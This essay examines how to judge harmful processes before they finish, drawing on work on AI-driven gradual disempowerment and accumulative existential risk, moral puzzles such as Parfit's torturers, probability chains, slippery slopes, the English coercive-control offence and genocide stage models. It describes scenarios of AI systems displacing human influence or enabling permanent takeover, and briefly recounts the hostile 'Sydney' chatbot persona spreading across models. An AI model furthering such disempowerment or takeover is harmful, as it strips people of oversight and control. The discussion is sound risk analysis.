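# Judging gradual harm before it is complete: the evaluation of harmful processes at intermediate stages

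## What does it mean to evaluate a harmful process before its endpoint?

Intermediate evaluation means assessing a harmful process after it has begun but before it reaches its final outcome. Observers can judge a harm that happens as a single event once the event is over, but other harms build up through many small changes, often in several parts of society at once. By the time the result of these changes is clear, it may be too late to alter it. Epidemiologists, ecologists, scholars of genocide and regulators of technology all face versions of this problem. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have taken it up more recently, because some expect the worst effects of AI to come gradually.

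*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of United States gross domestic product that pays for labour at around 60%, and notes that it has stayed close to that figure for over a century. Suppose that AI systems take over more and more work, so that the share falls to 40% while the economy doubles in size. Total pay would still rise by a third, from 60 units out of 100 to 80 out of 200. An evaluator who asks only about the final outcome, whether people have permanently lost the power to steer their economy, would answer no at 40%, just as at 60%. That evaluator would miss that the share has fallen a third of the way to zero and may still be falling. They would also fail to consider whether workers could still push the share back up, for instance through a strike that would hurt employers.

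The endpoint is the final outcome by which people usually judge a process, here the permanent loss of economic influence. An intermediate stage is any state of affairs between the beginning and the endpoint. The baseline is what the evaluator measures change against. It can be a fixed earlier state, such as the 60% share, or the course events would have taken without AI, which nobody observes and the evaluator has to estimate. The choice affects how much of the decline the evaluator attributes to AI. If the labour share would have fallen to 55% anyway, AI accounts for only 15 of the 20 lost points. An indicator is something observable that evaluators take to show how far the process has gone. The labour share is an imperfect indicator of economic influence, since people can also draw income from investments or from the state.

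### Harm done, harm to come, and what people can still reverse

Midway through a harmful process, an evaluator can assess three things, which may lead to different judgments. Realised harm is the harm that has already happened. Prospective harm is the further harm to expect from this point, weighted by its probability. Remaining reversibility is how much people could still undo or prevent with the means they actually have.

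Three hypothetical welfare offices each use an automated system to decide benefit claims. The Northgate office has wrongly refused 2,000 people. It will switch the system off next week, expects about 20 more errors before then, and still employs all its caseworkers. The Harbour office has wrongly refused only 50 people, but it is about to extend the system to a million claims. Its engineers see a 10% chance of a fault that would wrongly refuse one claim in fifty, or 20,000 claims, so the expected number of further wrongful refusals is 2,000. Staff could still turn the system off in an afternoon. The Hillside office has wrongly refused 50 people and expects to wrongly refuse 50 more. It has also dismissed the last employees who knew how to decide a claim by hand, and nobody kept the manuals. Northgate is the worst case for realised harm, Harbour for prospective harm, and Hillside for reversibility.

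Reversibility is the easiest of these to overlook, because nothing has to go wrong on the day it disappears. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes its loss part of the definition of the endpoint. Under that definition, people who survive are permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and permanently lack any realistic means of getting it back. Delegation alone does not meet the definition, because people delegate decisions all the time and keep the ability to change the rules. The word "realistic" matters because Hillside may have every legal right to return to human decisions and still be unable to do it.

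People who wait for the endpoint before judging a harmful process may still be unsure whether it has been reached. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, imagines a totalitarian regime that has just used AI to take over the world. Someone speaking shortly afterwards would naturally call this an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an outcome about as bad for the whole future. But that person cannot know that the regime will last. If the term covers only events that in fact destroy most of the future's value, there is some chance that no existential catastrophe has occurred. Greaves still thinks this is a reasonable definition, though she goes on to consider definitions based on expected value. Waiting improves the evidence but leaves fewer options, and when the endpoint includes permanence, even a late judgement is partly a forecast.

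### A decisive event or an accumulation

Writers on existential catastrophe have mostly thought of it as an event. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes a passage in which he takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event". On this view, a long run of setbacks that adds up to something terrible qualifies only if there is a point at which humanity fails.

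Kasirzadeh thinks that this picture has narrowed the study of AI. Its standard example is a superintelligent system (one far beyond human ability) that is told to make paperclips and seizes the world's resources to do so. She contrasts this "decisive" hypothesis with an "accumulative" one, in which a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens a society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Researchers usually classify such disruptions, such as disinformation, surveillance or lost jobs, as social or ethical risks and study them separately from existential risk. She compares them to greenhouse gas emissions, which are each minor.

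Ord's position is closer to hers than the contrast implies. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* collects passages in which he allows for slow catastrophes. On climate change, Ord writes that the disaster may come after this century, even though actions taken now make it almost inevitable. His estimate of the chance of catastrophe over the next hundred years is the chance of reaching the point of no return in that time, after which nobody can prevent the endpoint, regardless of when the damage appears. He also compares a civilisation that permanently gives up further progress to a child whose parents decide not to educate it. The child doesn't suffer immediately, but the choice may have fixed a terrible outcome.

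So a decisive moment need not be sudden or loud, and it can come at the end of a long process. The remaining disagreement is about causes, and therefore about where an evaluator should look. Someone who expects a single cause will watch the most powerful AI systems, while someone who expects an accumulation will want to know how much strain a society can still bear, long before it breaks down. A quiet point of no return may also be hard to date. Convergence Analysis cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who described a world going "off the rails" with perhaps no discrete point at which people agree that it has done so.

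### Kasirzadeh's four steps and the storm of 2040

Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complicated whole affect one another, to explain how small disruptions could add up. The process begins with a perturbation, a disturbance to one part of the system, such as a software bug in one AI model or a small error in automated trading. The disturbance then propagates to connected parts, as when the failure of one power station spreads through an electrical grid. Amplification can occur as it spreads, and Kasirzadeh describes two forms of it among AI systems. One system may build on another's faulty output and magnify the error, or a disturbance may grow each time it travels round a loop. The last step is a transition, in which the network reaches a critical threshold and a small further push moves it abruptly into a different state, much as a glass under rising pressure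 suddenly shatters.

Kasirzadeh uses the same scheme for a runaway superintelligence, so the steps alone do not distinguish her two hypotheses. In the decisive case, a single source of disturbance reaches practically every part of society and grows unchecked. In the accumulative case, many AI systems disturb particular parts of society (she concentrates on the economy, politics and the military), and the effects combine and reinforce one another. Each round leaves society less able to correct itself. She draws this path as a zigzag, in which local recoveries interrupt a general rise in fragility. This makes it harder to judge the process midway, because an evaluator who looks during a recovery will see things getting better.

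Her illustration is set in 2040. She calls it "the perfect storm MISTER", which stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits critical power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. Governments are too busy with their own crises to respond together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

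This is a thought experiment rather than a forecast, since Kasirzadeh stipulates the figures and attaches no probability to any step. The ending also makes it hard to tell how much the accumulated harm contributes to the collapse. Her hypothesis is that a modest disturbance could topple a society that has become fragile enough, but a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents is a large disturbance that would severely damage even a healthy society. To isolate the effect of fragility, one would have to keep the disturbance small and check whether it topples a fragile society but not a healthy one. Simulations, which Kasirzadeh recommends as future work, might do that.

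She also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread this way, but much weaker evidence for a collapse without recovery, since most of what it disrupted did recover.

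### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. This could happen without any trigger or visible collapse. They start from the claim that these systems currently serve people fairly well, though not necessarily completely or justly, and ask why. One reason is that people act deliberately to influence them by voting, going on strike, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. The other is that firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so neither can neglect people beyond a certain point. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this need may do more than voting to keep the systems serving people, and that it is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

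Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and households can spend mainly because the economy needs their work and pays them for it. If AI systems do that work better and more cheaply, firms that insist on human staff and close human oversight will become less competitive than firms that do not. Workers will then no longer receive most of the money, and firms will produce for whoever does. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative version of this harm, in which people stay comfortable while their share of economic decisions shrinks, from an absolute one, in which they can no longer afford land, energy or food. Early signs may be misleading. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues plot, based loosely on simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise during the first period of automation and then collapse before automation is complete. An evaluator who had only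 the wage figures from that first period would conclude that workers were doing better.

Ideas and customs have always needed people to carry them, and those that ruined the communities that held them tended to disappear along with those communities. This loosely limited how harmful a culture could become. But AI systems can increasingly produce, select and pass on cultural material themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies could then take on the same manner after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the harm was small, but the example shows a cultural pattern spreading partly because machines reproduce it easily.

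For the state, they have a precedent in rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue and tend to be less accountable to their citizens because they depend less on taxing them. A government that drew most of its income from AI companies might become less accountable in the same way. It could also automate much of its police and army, and so lose the human officers who sometimes refuse orders. This domain has the strongest historical support of the three, but it is still an inference that AI revenue would affect governments as oil revenue has.

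*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) extends the argument about government. Each time an institution bypasses human judgement because it is slow and expensive, the people in it lose some of the expertise and standing they would need to contest later decisions. By the end, citizens still have the vote and officials still have formal authority, but power has moved to automated processes. If that is right, some obvious indicators, such as election turnout or the number of oversight boards, are useless because they could hold steady throughout. This is why Kulveit and colleagues want more direct measures of human influence.

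Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a healthy institution would rescue an ailing one, partly because influence between domains can do harm as readily as good. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape government policy and public attitudes. A remedy in one domain can also move the problem to another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, the payments make up for an economic loss, but citizens lose political leverage because they now depend on the state while the state no longer depends on their taxes. An evaluator who scored the economy on its own would count those payments as pure gain. The incentives to replace people are also much the same everywhere, so there is little reason to expect one domain to resist when the others do not.

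### Would society stand by?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues for treating society as passive. He argues that both consider only feedback that reinforces the risk, and that they say little about organised resistance, although disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked it: English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and screenwriters have recently gone on strike over AI. He also objects that gradual scenarios tend to assume AI will spread fairly uniformly across the world, although the European Union, China and the United States already regulate it very differently.

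Some of this is too strong. Kasirzadeh's zigzag allows for recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice and coordinate, and answer that competitors would displace those who resist and that an automated security apparatus could stop protests before they gathered force. Jedlička's history is also mixed evidence, since he grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. But neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues offer a way to estimate how strong resistance would be relative to the pressures against it, so the claim that the loss would be "effectively irreversible" is a conjecture about politics. An intermediate evaluation that simply extends the present trend may therefore overstate the prospective harm.

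A further complication in Jedlička's argument is that publishing an evaluation of a process can change the process. He recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of depositors who believe that their bank will fail, withdraw their savings, and thereby make it fail. People respond to what they believe about a situation, and a published evaluation helps shape those beliefs. A warning that citizens are losing influence might rouse the opposition that saves it, or it might convince them that opposition is pointless. A forecast that proves wrong after such a warning may therefore have been sound when it was made.

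### The objection from complexity

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that, with so many interacting parts, tracking and predicting the cumulative effect of many small disruptions may be impractical or even impossible, which would make the accumulative model of little use for assessing risk. She replies that the complexity is an advantage, because researchers who acknowledge how the domains depend on one another can design better-targeted monitoring. Such monitoring would follow critical thresholds, measure how effects compound and detect early signs of instability. She proposes a network of oversight bodies, each of which would watch one sector and share its data with the rest, and compares them to the financial regulators who look out for risks to the whole banking system.

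The reply is a reasonable account of what is needed, but it does not show that the monitoring can work. Kasirzadeh says that such systems would require significant development. She leaves the values of the critical thresholds to other research, and lists how to recognise that a society is approaching one as an open question. The sceptic can therefore agree that an accumulative catastrophe is possible and that advance warning would be very useful, but still doubt that anyone could tell from the data whether a society is close to collapse or only going through a bad decade.

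## How can a process be judged when its beginning looks negligible?

Suppose labour's share of national income falls from 60% to 59.9% in a year. An evaluator could ignore this because the loss is too small to do anyone noticeable harm, or because one year's figure gives almost no indication of whether the share will keep falling. These reasons are different. A trivial step can be a reliable sign of what will follow, like the first small spots of a disease that nearly always runs its course, and a step can do serious damage without leading to further harm, as when a factory closes and its workers soon find other jobs. Moral philosophers have mostly studied the size of the steps, whereas where a process is heading is mainly a question of probability.

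### The heap, the torturers and the self-torturer

The sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap, starts from two premises that seem true. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain to something that is not a heap never makes it a heap. It follows that two grains are not a heap, nor are three, and repeating the step enough times leads to the plainly false conclusion that a million grains are not a heap. "Heap" is vague, in that there seems to be no exact number of grains at which it begins to apply. Philosophers still disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong.

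An argument of the same form seems to show that a gradual process does no harm. If no step makes things worse, it is hard to see how the last state could be worse than the first. Many writers still accept that it could be. Regan (2000), in *Perceiving Imperceptible Harms*, calls this the "ex nihilo" claim, because the badness of the whole series would have to come from nothing.

Derek Parfit presented a moral version of this problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, a machine gives a victim electric shocks, and a thousand torturers each turn its dial up by one notch. The lowest setting delivers no current and the highest causes excruciating pain, but the victim cannot tell any setting from the next. Each torturer can therefore claim that the victim would have been in just as much pain without his turn. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*,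 finds the same structure in everyday life. One fewer driver would leave climate change just as bad, and one vote will not change who wins a national election.

In Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer (1990), one person makes all the choices. As Tenenbaum and Raffman describe it in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, a woman wears a device that gives her a constant shock, which she cannot feel at the lowest setting. Someone offers her $100,000 to move the dial up one setting. She will not feel the difference, so she accepts. She then gets the same offer again and again, and she can never turn the dial back. Each offer seems worth taking for the same reason as the last. But if she keeps accepting, she ends up very rich and in unbearable pain, and would gladly return all the money to be back where she started.

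Her preferences are circular, because she prefers each setting, with its payment, to the one before, yet prefers the first setting to the last. This is puzzling because her preferences are so ordinary. Most people would accept a large sum for a change they cannot feel, and most would refuse a life of agony no matter how much they were offered.

Gradual harms in a society can come from many agents acting separately or from one agent acting repeatedly. Thousands of firms may each automate a few jobs, like Parfit's torturers, who may never meet. Or one government may extend the same emergency powers every year, like Quinn's self-torturer, who knows exactly what she has already accepted and what is coming.

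### Judging the acts together

Parfit proposes that an act can be wrong even if it harms nobody, because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. In his example, each torturer acts wrongly because the thousand turns of the dial together cause great pain.

Nefsky objects that this does not explain which acts belong to the set. A torturer whose turn makes no difference can ask why that turn belongs with the ones that cause the harm. She considers a more developed version by the philosopher Christopher Kutz, who holds that people take part in a collective action when they intend to do their share of a joint project. If two people go on a picnic and one ruins a flower bed by spreading the blanket on it while the other fetches the drinks, the second may owe the gardener an apology too. But he did nothing wrong, so sharing in a collective action does not by itself explain why anyone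 ought to have acted differently. Drivers also do not intend to take part in any joint project of warming the planet. Nefsky concludes that appeals to participation or fairness do not apply unless the individual act could play a significant part in bringing about the outcome.

This is a serious objection to Parfit's principle as an account of blame. It matters less for evaluating a process, because an evaluator can find that a thousand turns of the dial have caused agony without deciding how much of it to assign to each torturer. The membership problem arises again, however, when the evaluator decides what counts as a single process. In Kasirzadeh's imagined storm of 2040, lost jobs, fabricated videos and intrusive surveillance come from different companies with different aims. They belong in one assessment only if they interact, for instance because people who distrust the news are harder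 to organise against surveillance. The evaluator has to show this interaction, since listing the harms together does not establish that they form one process.

### Is every step really harmless?

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, thinks the cases are misdescribed. In many of them, most acts make no difference but an occasional one triggers a large change. Villagers may each take an extra fish without any effect until one catch leaves too few fish to breed, and the population crashes. Or if a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens every time he has sold 25, a customer who buys one has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order that would cause 25 more birds to suffer. On average, the purchase causes the suffering of one chicken.

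Kagan argues that a small chance of a large harm counts as an expected harm. If *n* acts together cause a harm of size *B* and bring a total benefit of *g*, and each is equally likely to trigger the harm, then each has an expected harm of *B*/*n* and a benefit of *g*/*n*. Whenever *B* exceeds *g*, each act's expected harm exceeds its benefit, even though the act will most likely not trigger the harm.

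The calculation depends on what the shopper knows. Kagan imagines an organisation that reliably tells a shopper that exactly 66 other chickens will sell that day. The shopper's would be the 67th, which is not a multiple of 25, so the purchase is harmless. Similarly, officials who knew that a society was far from any threshold could reasonably regard one more small disruption as safe, but they seldom know this. The thresholds in Kasirzadeh's model are still unknown, so an evaluator who uses it is in the position of an ordinary shopper, who doesn't know how many other chickens will sell.

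Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, rejects the appeal to expected consequences. According to the inefficacy objection, an individual act might make a difference, but the chance is too small to affect whether the act is permissible. A small chance alone doesn't show this, because the harm may be correspondingly large. But the objection has some force where a system has a lot of slack. If a butcher orders by habit and throws away what he does not sell, a customer's chance of causing an extra order may be far below 1 in 25. The average harm per act is therefore a poor estimate of the next act's effect unless the evaluator knows something about how the system responds.

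Some cases seem to contain no trigger, because each act makes a difference too small to feel. Kagan argues that such cases cannot exist. If the victim of the shock machine is asked whether he is in pain when it is off, he will say no. If each level felt exactly like the one below it, he would have to give the same answer at every level, including the thousandth, where he is in agony. At least one level must therefore feel different from the one below it, though the only sign of this may be that he hesitates for the first time before answering.

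Nefsky replied to Kagan in the same journal in 2011. Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, summarises the difficulties that Nefsky and others have raised. Arguments like Kagan's may depend on doubtful claims about how reliably people report their experiences, or on contested views about vagueness and the sorites. The victim has to change his answer somewhere, and he might do so between two levels that feel exactly alike. Kagan had anticipated part of this, and answers that the reports are immediate and spontaneous descriptions of how the victim feels, so a change in them is a change the victim can perceive. *What Is the Point of Helping?* sides with Nefsky and calls Kagan's approach untenable. At the least, a different answer is weaker evidence of a different feeling when the question uses a vague word such as "pain".

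Elga's own argument compares two lotteries instead of relying on the victim's reports. Each lottery has a thousand equally likely outcomes. One gives the victim a shock between level 0 and level 999. The other raises every outcome by one level, so the shock falls between level 1 and level 1,000. If no level is worse than the one below it, the victim is no worse off in the raised lottery, whichever outcome comes up. Swapping the first lottery for the second should therefore be harmless. But both lotteries contain levels 1 to 999 with the same probabilities, so the swap only replaces a one-in-a-thousand chance of no pain with an equal chance of horrible pain, which is plainly worse. Some level must therefore be worse than the one below it.

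Elga adds that on some theories of vagueness this conclusion holds even though no particular level can truly be called the one where the harm begins. People often defend gradual processes by asking critics to name the step that did the damage. On Elga's argument, a critic who cannot name it may still be right that some of the steps did harm.

The dispute about feelings concerns only some gradual harms. Many others are not sensations, and instruments or financial accounts can record changes that nobody notices. A household that loses 0.1% of its income is slightly poorer whether or not anyone in it can tell. Kagan accepts that harms of this sort may be real without being perceptible, and he limits his difficult cases to harms such as pain, where the feeling is what matters. The blog post *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) claims that in all such cases either many contributions each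 make a very small difference or a few trigger large ones.

### An acceptable place to stop

According to White (2017), the most common answer to the self-torturer's puzzle is that she should choose a reasonable stopping point before she begins and keep to it. In his version of this answer, Michael Bratman explains why she should not change her mind along the way. If she planned to stop at setting 25 and goes past it, she has little reason to expect she will keep any later resolution, so she can foresee continuing to the last setting and regretting it.

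Tenenbaum and Raffman find this unconvincing. The last setting is plainly unacceptable, so a rational person has good reason to expect she will stop before it, with or without a plan. If she goes on to setting 26 and stops there, she has an extra $100,000 and a level of pain she cannot distinguish from the one she planned, so it is hard to see what she did wrong.

Tenenbaum and Raffman compare the self-torturer to someone writing a book. No particular hour of work is necessary to finish the book, and reading one more newspaper article will not prevent it, but a writer who always reads one more article will never finish. They therefore judge such projects over the whole period they take up, so a pattern of choices can be irrational even if no single choice in it is. The writer must work often enough to produce an acceptable book. At any given moment, she is permitted to work on it even if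 she would enjoy something else more, but she is not required to. The self-torturer has two projects of this kind, making enough money and living a life relatively free of pain, and she acts rationally if she stops at any point that is acceptable for both.

The same step can therefore deserve a different judgement depending on whether it stands alone. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine Barry, who has chronic back pain and receives a one-time offer of $100,000 for an injection that will make it imperceptibly worse. They argue that he may take the money even if he is already in as much pain as the self-torturer would be when she ought to stop. They also imagine a self-torturer with amnesia, who forgets every previous offer and has no reason to expect another. He seems rational each time he accepts, even as the offers lead him to agony. Officials who review each extension of a policy without looking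 at the earlier ones are in much the same position, although they could usually have checked the records.

White considers both the plan-based answer and Tenenbaum and Raffman's answer incomplete. In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson argues that their case for revising the usual theory of rational choice cannot succeed if vague projects are merely instances of the sorites, and that it does not work even for the self-torturer. If Elson is right, the puzzle gives less reason to abandon the usual theory, but an evaluator would still have to consider the series as well as its parts.

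The more practical weakness is that an acceptable range has no clear edge. A person who cares about her own pain may well stop in time. But in an institution, each successive official can reason that one more step is still acceptable and leave it to someone else to stop. Tenenbaum and Raffman concede that some people may be able to stop only at a planned point. Institutions often seem to be like this, which is a reason for them to fix a limit in advance, even when a slightly different limit would have been equally good.

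### A hundred losses of 1%

A regulator who judges each step separately can miss almost any amount of total damage. Suppose that a wetland loses 1% of its remaining area every year for a century. By the end, it has lost about 63% of its original area, since 0.99^100 is about 0.37. A regulator who intervenes only when the wetland loses more than 5% in a single year would never have intervened.

Comparing the wetland with an older survey helps only if that survey is old enough. A regulator who compares each survey with the one five years earlier will find a loss of 4.9% every time and still not react. A regulator who uses the original 1,000 hectares as the baseline will react in the sixth year, when the total loss reaches 5.9%. Measuring the loss in hectares can also mislead. The wetland shrinks by 10 hectares in the first year and by less than 4 in the hundredth, so an official could truthfully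 report that the damage is slowing, although the wetland is still losing the same percentage of its remaining area each year.

The fixed baseline measures the harm already done, but the regulator still needs some other reason to believe that the losses will continue. If a wetland lost 6% of its area over six years, the baseline would trigger the same alarm whether the wetland then kept shrinking or stayed the same size permanently.

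### A mild view of the origin and a severe view of the middle

An evaluator who asks where a process is leading must decide whether to judge its beginning by what eventually happened or by what people could reasonably have expected at the time. Greaves calls these *ex post* and *ex ante* in her work on existential catastrophe. The ex post definition covers only events that in fact destroy most of the future's value. An ex ante definition is based on the loss of expected value, which weights each possible future by its probability.

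Greaves illustrates the difference between ex post and ex ante definitions of existential catastrophe with a case in which someone helps a stranger across the road. This slightly alters later lives, including who meets whom and which children are born, and leads unpredictably to a permanent totalitarian takeover a century later. On the ex post definition, helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this arguably a little strange, though possibly correct. The conclusion is not alarming, because nobody could have foreseen the result, and refusing to help was equally likely to lead to disaster. She prefers an ex ante definition, which counts an event as a catastrophe if it permanently removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, given the evaluator's evidence.

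An ex ante judgement can change because the world has changed or because the evaluator has learned something, and Greaves distinguishes the two. She imagines a dictatorship that has secretly used AI to make itself permanent, while everyone outside its inner circle still hopes to overthrow it. When people discover the truth, their expectations collapse, but the catastrophe had already happened at the takeover. Someone assessing a gradual harm can also confuse the discovery of a harm with its occurrence. Concern may rise sharply when a new survey reveals a bad situation, even though the harm built up over the previous twenty years.

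Greaves considers one definition of catastrophe that could cover a series of small losses, though she does not discuss such a series and inclines towards a different definition. Most of her definitions apply to one event at a time. Under this one, a catastrophe has occurred between two dates if the expected value of the future, given the objective chances at each date, has dropped by a large fraction of its earlier value. She suggests that 90% could count as a large fraction, but that 50% would also be reasonable. If expected value fell by 1% of what remained each year, the total loss would pass 50% in the 69th year and 90% in the 230th, although no single year's loss would come close to either threshold. However, the definition does not fix the starting date, so an evaluator who moved it forward every January would never find a catastrophe in this series.

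A simple example shows how far expectations can shift between the beginning and the middle of a process. Suppose a process has ten stages, and at each stage before the last it has a 0.7 chance of advancing and otherwise stops for good. To get from stage 1 to stage 10 it must advance nine times, so its chance of reaching the end is 0.7⁹, or about 4%.

| Present stage | Advances still needed | Chance of reaching the endpoint | Out of 1,000 processes that begin, number that get this far |
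|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4% | 1,000 |
| 3 | 7 | 8% | 490 |
| 6 | 4 | 24% | 168 |
| 9 | 1 | 70% | 58 |
| 10 | 0 | reached | 40 |

If 10,000 people would lose their livelihoods at the endpoint, the prospective harm is about 400 livelihoods at stage 1, 2,400 at stage 6 and 7,000 at stage 9. An official who took a mild view of the process at stage 1 and a colleague who takes a severe view at stage 6 can therefore both be right, and may agree about every probability in the table. The difference between their views does not prove that the official was careless or justify dismissing the colleague's alarm.

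The right-hand column also explains why the beginnings of disasters look more ominous in retrospect than they did at the time. All 40 processes that reached the endpoint passed through stage 1, but so did the 960 that stopped. Historians who study only the 40 will find the same early signs in every one and may conclude that those signs reliably predict disaster, but they would need to study the 960 as well to know whether that is true.

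The beginning of a process can be serious even when the chance of reaching the endpoint is only 4%, and it would be extremely serious if the endpoint were mass killing. The best stage at which to act also depends on more than the probabilities, since a process may be much easier to stop early.

The chain is an illustration, and it assumes that the chance of advancing is the same at every stage and independent of what came before. Real processes may not pass through orderly stages, and even when they do, reaching the middle may be evidence of what kind of process it is. Suppose that half of all processes have a 0.5 chance of advancing at each stage, the other half have a 0.9 chance, and nobody can tell them apart at the start. The average is still 0.7, but most of the weaker processes stop early, so about 95% of those that reach stage 6 are of the stronger kind. The chance of reaching the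 endpoint is then about 19% from stage 1 and 63% from stage 6. An evaluator who assumed a constant 0.7 would greatly underestimate the risk at both points. The evaluator could also overestimate it if, as Jedlička expects, people begin to organise against a process once it has gone far enough to frighten them.

### When a slippery slope is real

People who object to a modest first step because of where it might lead are making a slippery-slope argument. Textbooks often list this as a fallacy, and the ten-stage chain shows one way it can be. Each advance in the chain is more likely than not, yet the process will probably stop before the end. Someone who argues that the endpoint is likely because each step is likely to follow from the last has failed to multiply the probabilities. Others rely on the sorites paradox, arguing that if no sharp line separates the first step from the last, accepting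 the first commits people to the last. But a government can set a speed limit of 70 miles an hour without being able to explain why 71 is dangerous and 70 is not.

A slippery slope argument is much stronger when its author can explain how one step would make the next more likely. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh describes several ways this happens in law and politics. Street cameras can illustrate four of them. A city that has already paid for cameras can add facial recognition at a lower cost than a city with none. Residents who see that the law permits cameras may come to think surveillance is acceptable. Voters with little time for politics may not bother to oppose an extension that differs only slightly from what they already have. The companies and officials who run the cameras may gain influence they can use to ask for more.

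People's tolerance of small changes is particularly relevant to gradual harm. Imperceptible steps are hard to judge, and because people tolerate them, they lead to further steps. A proposal to install the whole system at once might provoke a campaign that defeats it, while ten small extensions might each pass without provoking one.

Such mechanisms justify concern about the first step only to the extent that they make later steps more likely. In the ten-stage chain, raising the chance of each advance from 0.7 to 0.9 would raise the chance of reaching the end from 4% to 39%. A critic of the cameras would need evidence that buying them has this kind of effect, perhaps from cities that bought them earlier. The critic would also have to consider what would happen if the city did not buy them, since refusing the cameras will do little to prevent facial recognition if it is coming anyway.

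### Coercive control: judging a course of conduct

The criminal law of England and Wales provides an example of judging a harmful process as a whole. A man may read his partner's messages, take charge of her money, criticise her friends until she stops seeing them and demand to know where she has been. On any one day, he may do nothing that would be a crime by itself. Section 76 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 made controlling or coercive behaviour in an intimate or family relationship an offence, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison.

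The prosecution has to prove four things:

1. The defendant repeatedly or continuously engaged in controlling or coercive behaviour towards the other person.
2. The two were personally connected at the time, for example as partners, former partners or relatives. Since 2023 they need not have been living together.
3. The behaviour had a serious effect on the victim.
4. The defendant knew, or ought to have known, that it would have that effect.

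Under the Act, behaviour has a serious effect if it made the victim fear on at least two occasions that the defendant would use violence, or if it caused the victim serious alarm or distress with a substantial adverse effect on their usual day-to-day activities. A defendant "ought to know" whatever a reasonable person with the same information would know. The Act also provides a defence for someone who believed he was acting in the victim's best interests and whose behaviour was reasonable in all the circumstances, such as a man who keeps his wife with dementia from going out alone. The defence is not available if the behaviour made the victim fear violence.

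This follows Parfit in judging the acts together, so it avoids the torturers' excuse. A defendant cannot escape conviction merely by showing that each act was minor, because the court considers the effect of the behaviour as a whole and what he should have realised about it. The prosecution does not have to wait for or predict an endpoint such as serious injury or death, since the offence depends on harm the victim has already suffered.

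The Act can do this partly because it deals with an unusually clear case. One person is responsible for the whole course of conduct, so it is easy to tell which acts belong together, and the victim can describe how her life has changed. When thousands of firms each automate a few jobs, no one is responsible for the whole process, and the people affected may not know what their lives would otherwise have been like. Because the Act requires a serious effect, it also applies only after considerable harm. This requirement protects defendants from punishment for behaviour that would have come to nothing, but it gives a victim little help while the behaviour still looks negligible.

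## Do stage models show how far a process has gone?

People who try to prevent genocide cannot wait, as a criminal court can, until a victim has suffered a serious effect. They have spent decades looking for signs that a country is moving towards mass killing, and several have arranged those signs in stages. A stage model seems well suited to evaluating an unfinished process, because an evaluator could identify the current stage and see how much of the process remains.

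### Stanton's stages

The best-known stage model is Gregory Stanton's model of genocide. Stanton, a former law professor who founded Genocide Watch, presented it at the US State Department in 1996. He had first developed it in 1987 after studying the Holocaust, the Armenian and Cambodian genocides, and others, according to the Perpetrator Studies Network's *The Ten Stages of Genocide* (2023). The model originally had eight stages, and he added Discrimination and Persecution in 2012.

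| Stage in the 2012 version | Number in the older version | What an observer would look for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Classification | 1 | People divide society into "us" and "them" |
| 2. Symbolisation | 2 | Names, badges or clothing mark out a group |
| 3. Discrimination | none | Laws restrict the group's rights |
| 4. Dehumanisation | 3 | Propaganda compares the group to vermin or disease |
| 5. Organisation | 4 | The state or others train and arm militias |
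| 6. Polarisation | 5 | Extremists dominate politics and silence moderates |
| 7. Preparation | 6 | Leaders stir up fear of the group and present the coming violence as self-defence |
| 8. Persecution | none | Authorities segregate, deport or torture members of the group |
| 9. Extermination | 7 | Mass killing |
| 10. Denial | 8 | Perpetrators hide evidence and block investigations |

In *The Eight Stages of Genocide*, Stanton (1998) writes that genocide is "not a linear process". He means later stages logically require earlier ones, which continue to operate alongside them. He has since compared the stages to a nested Russian doll with Classification at the centre.

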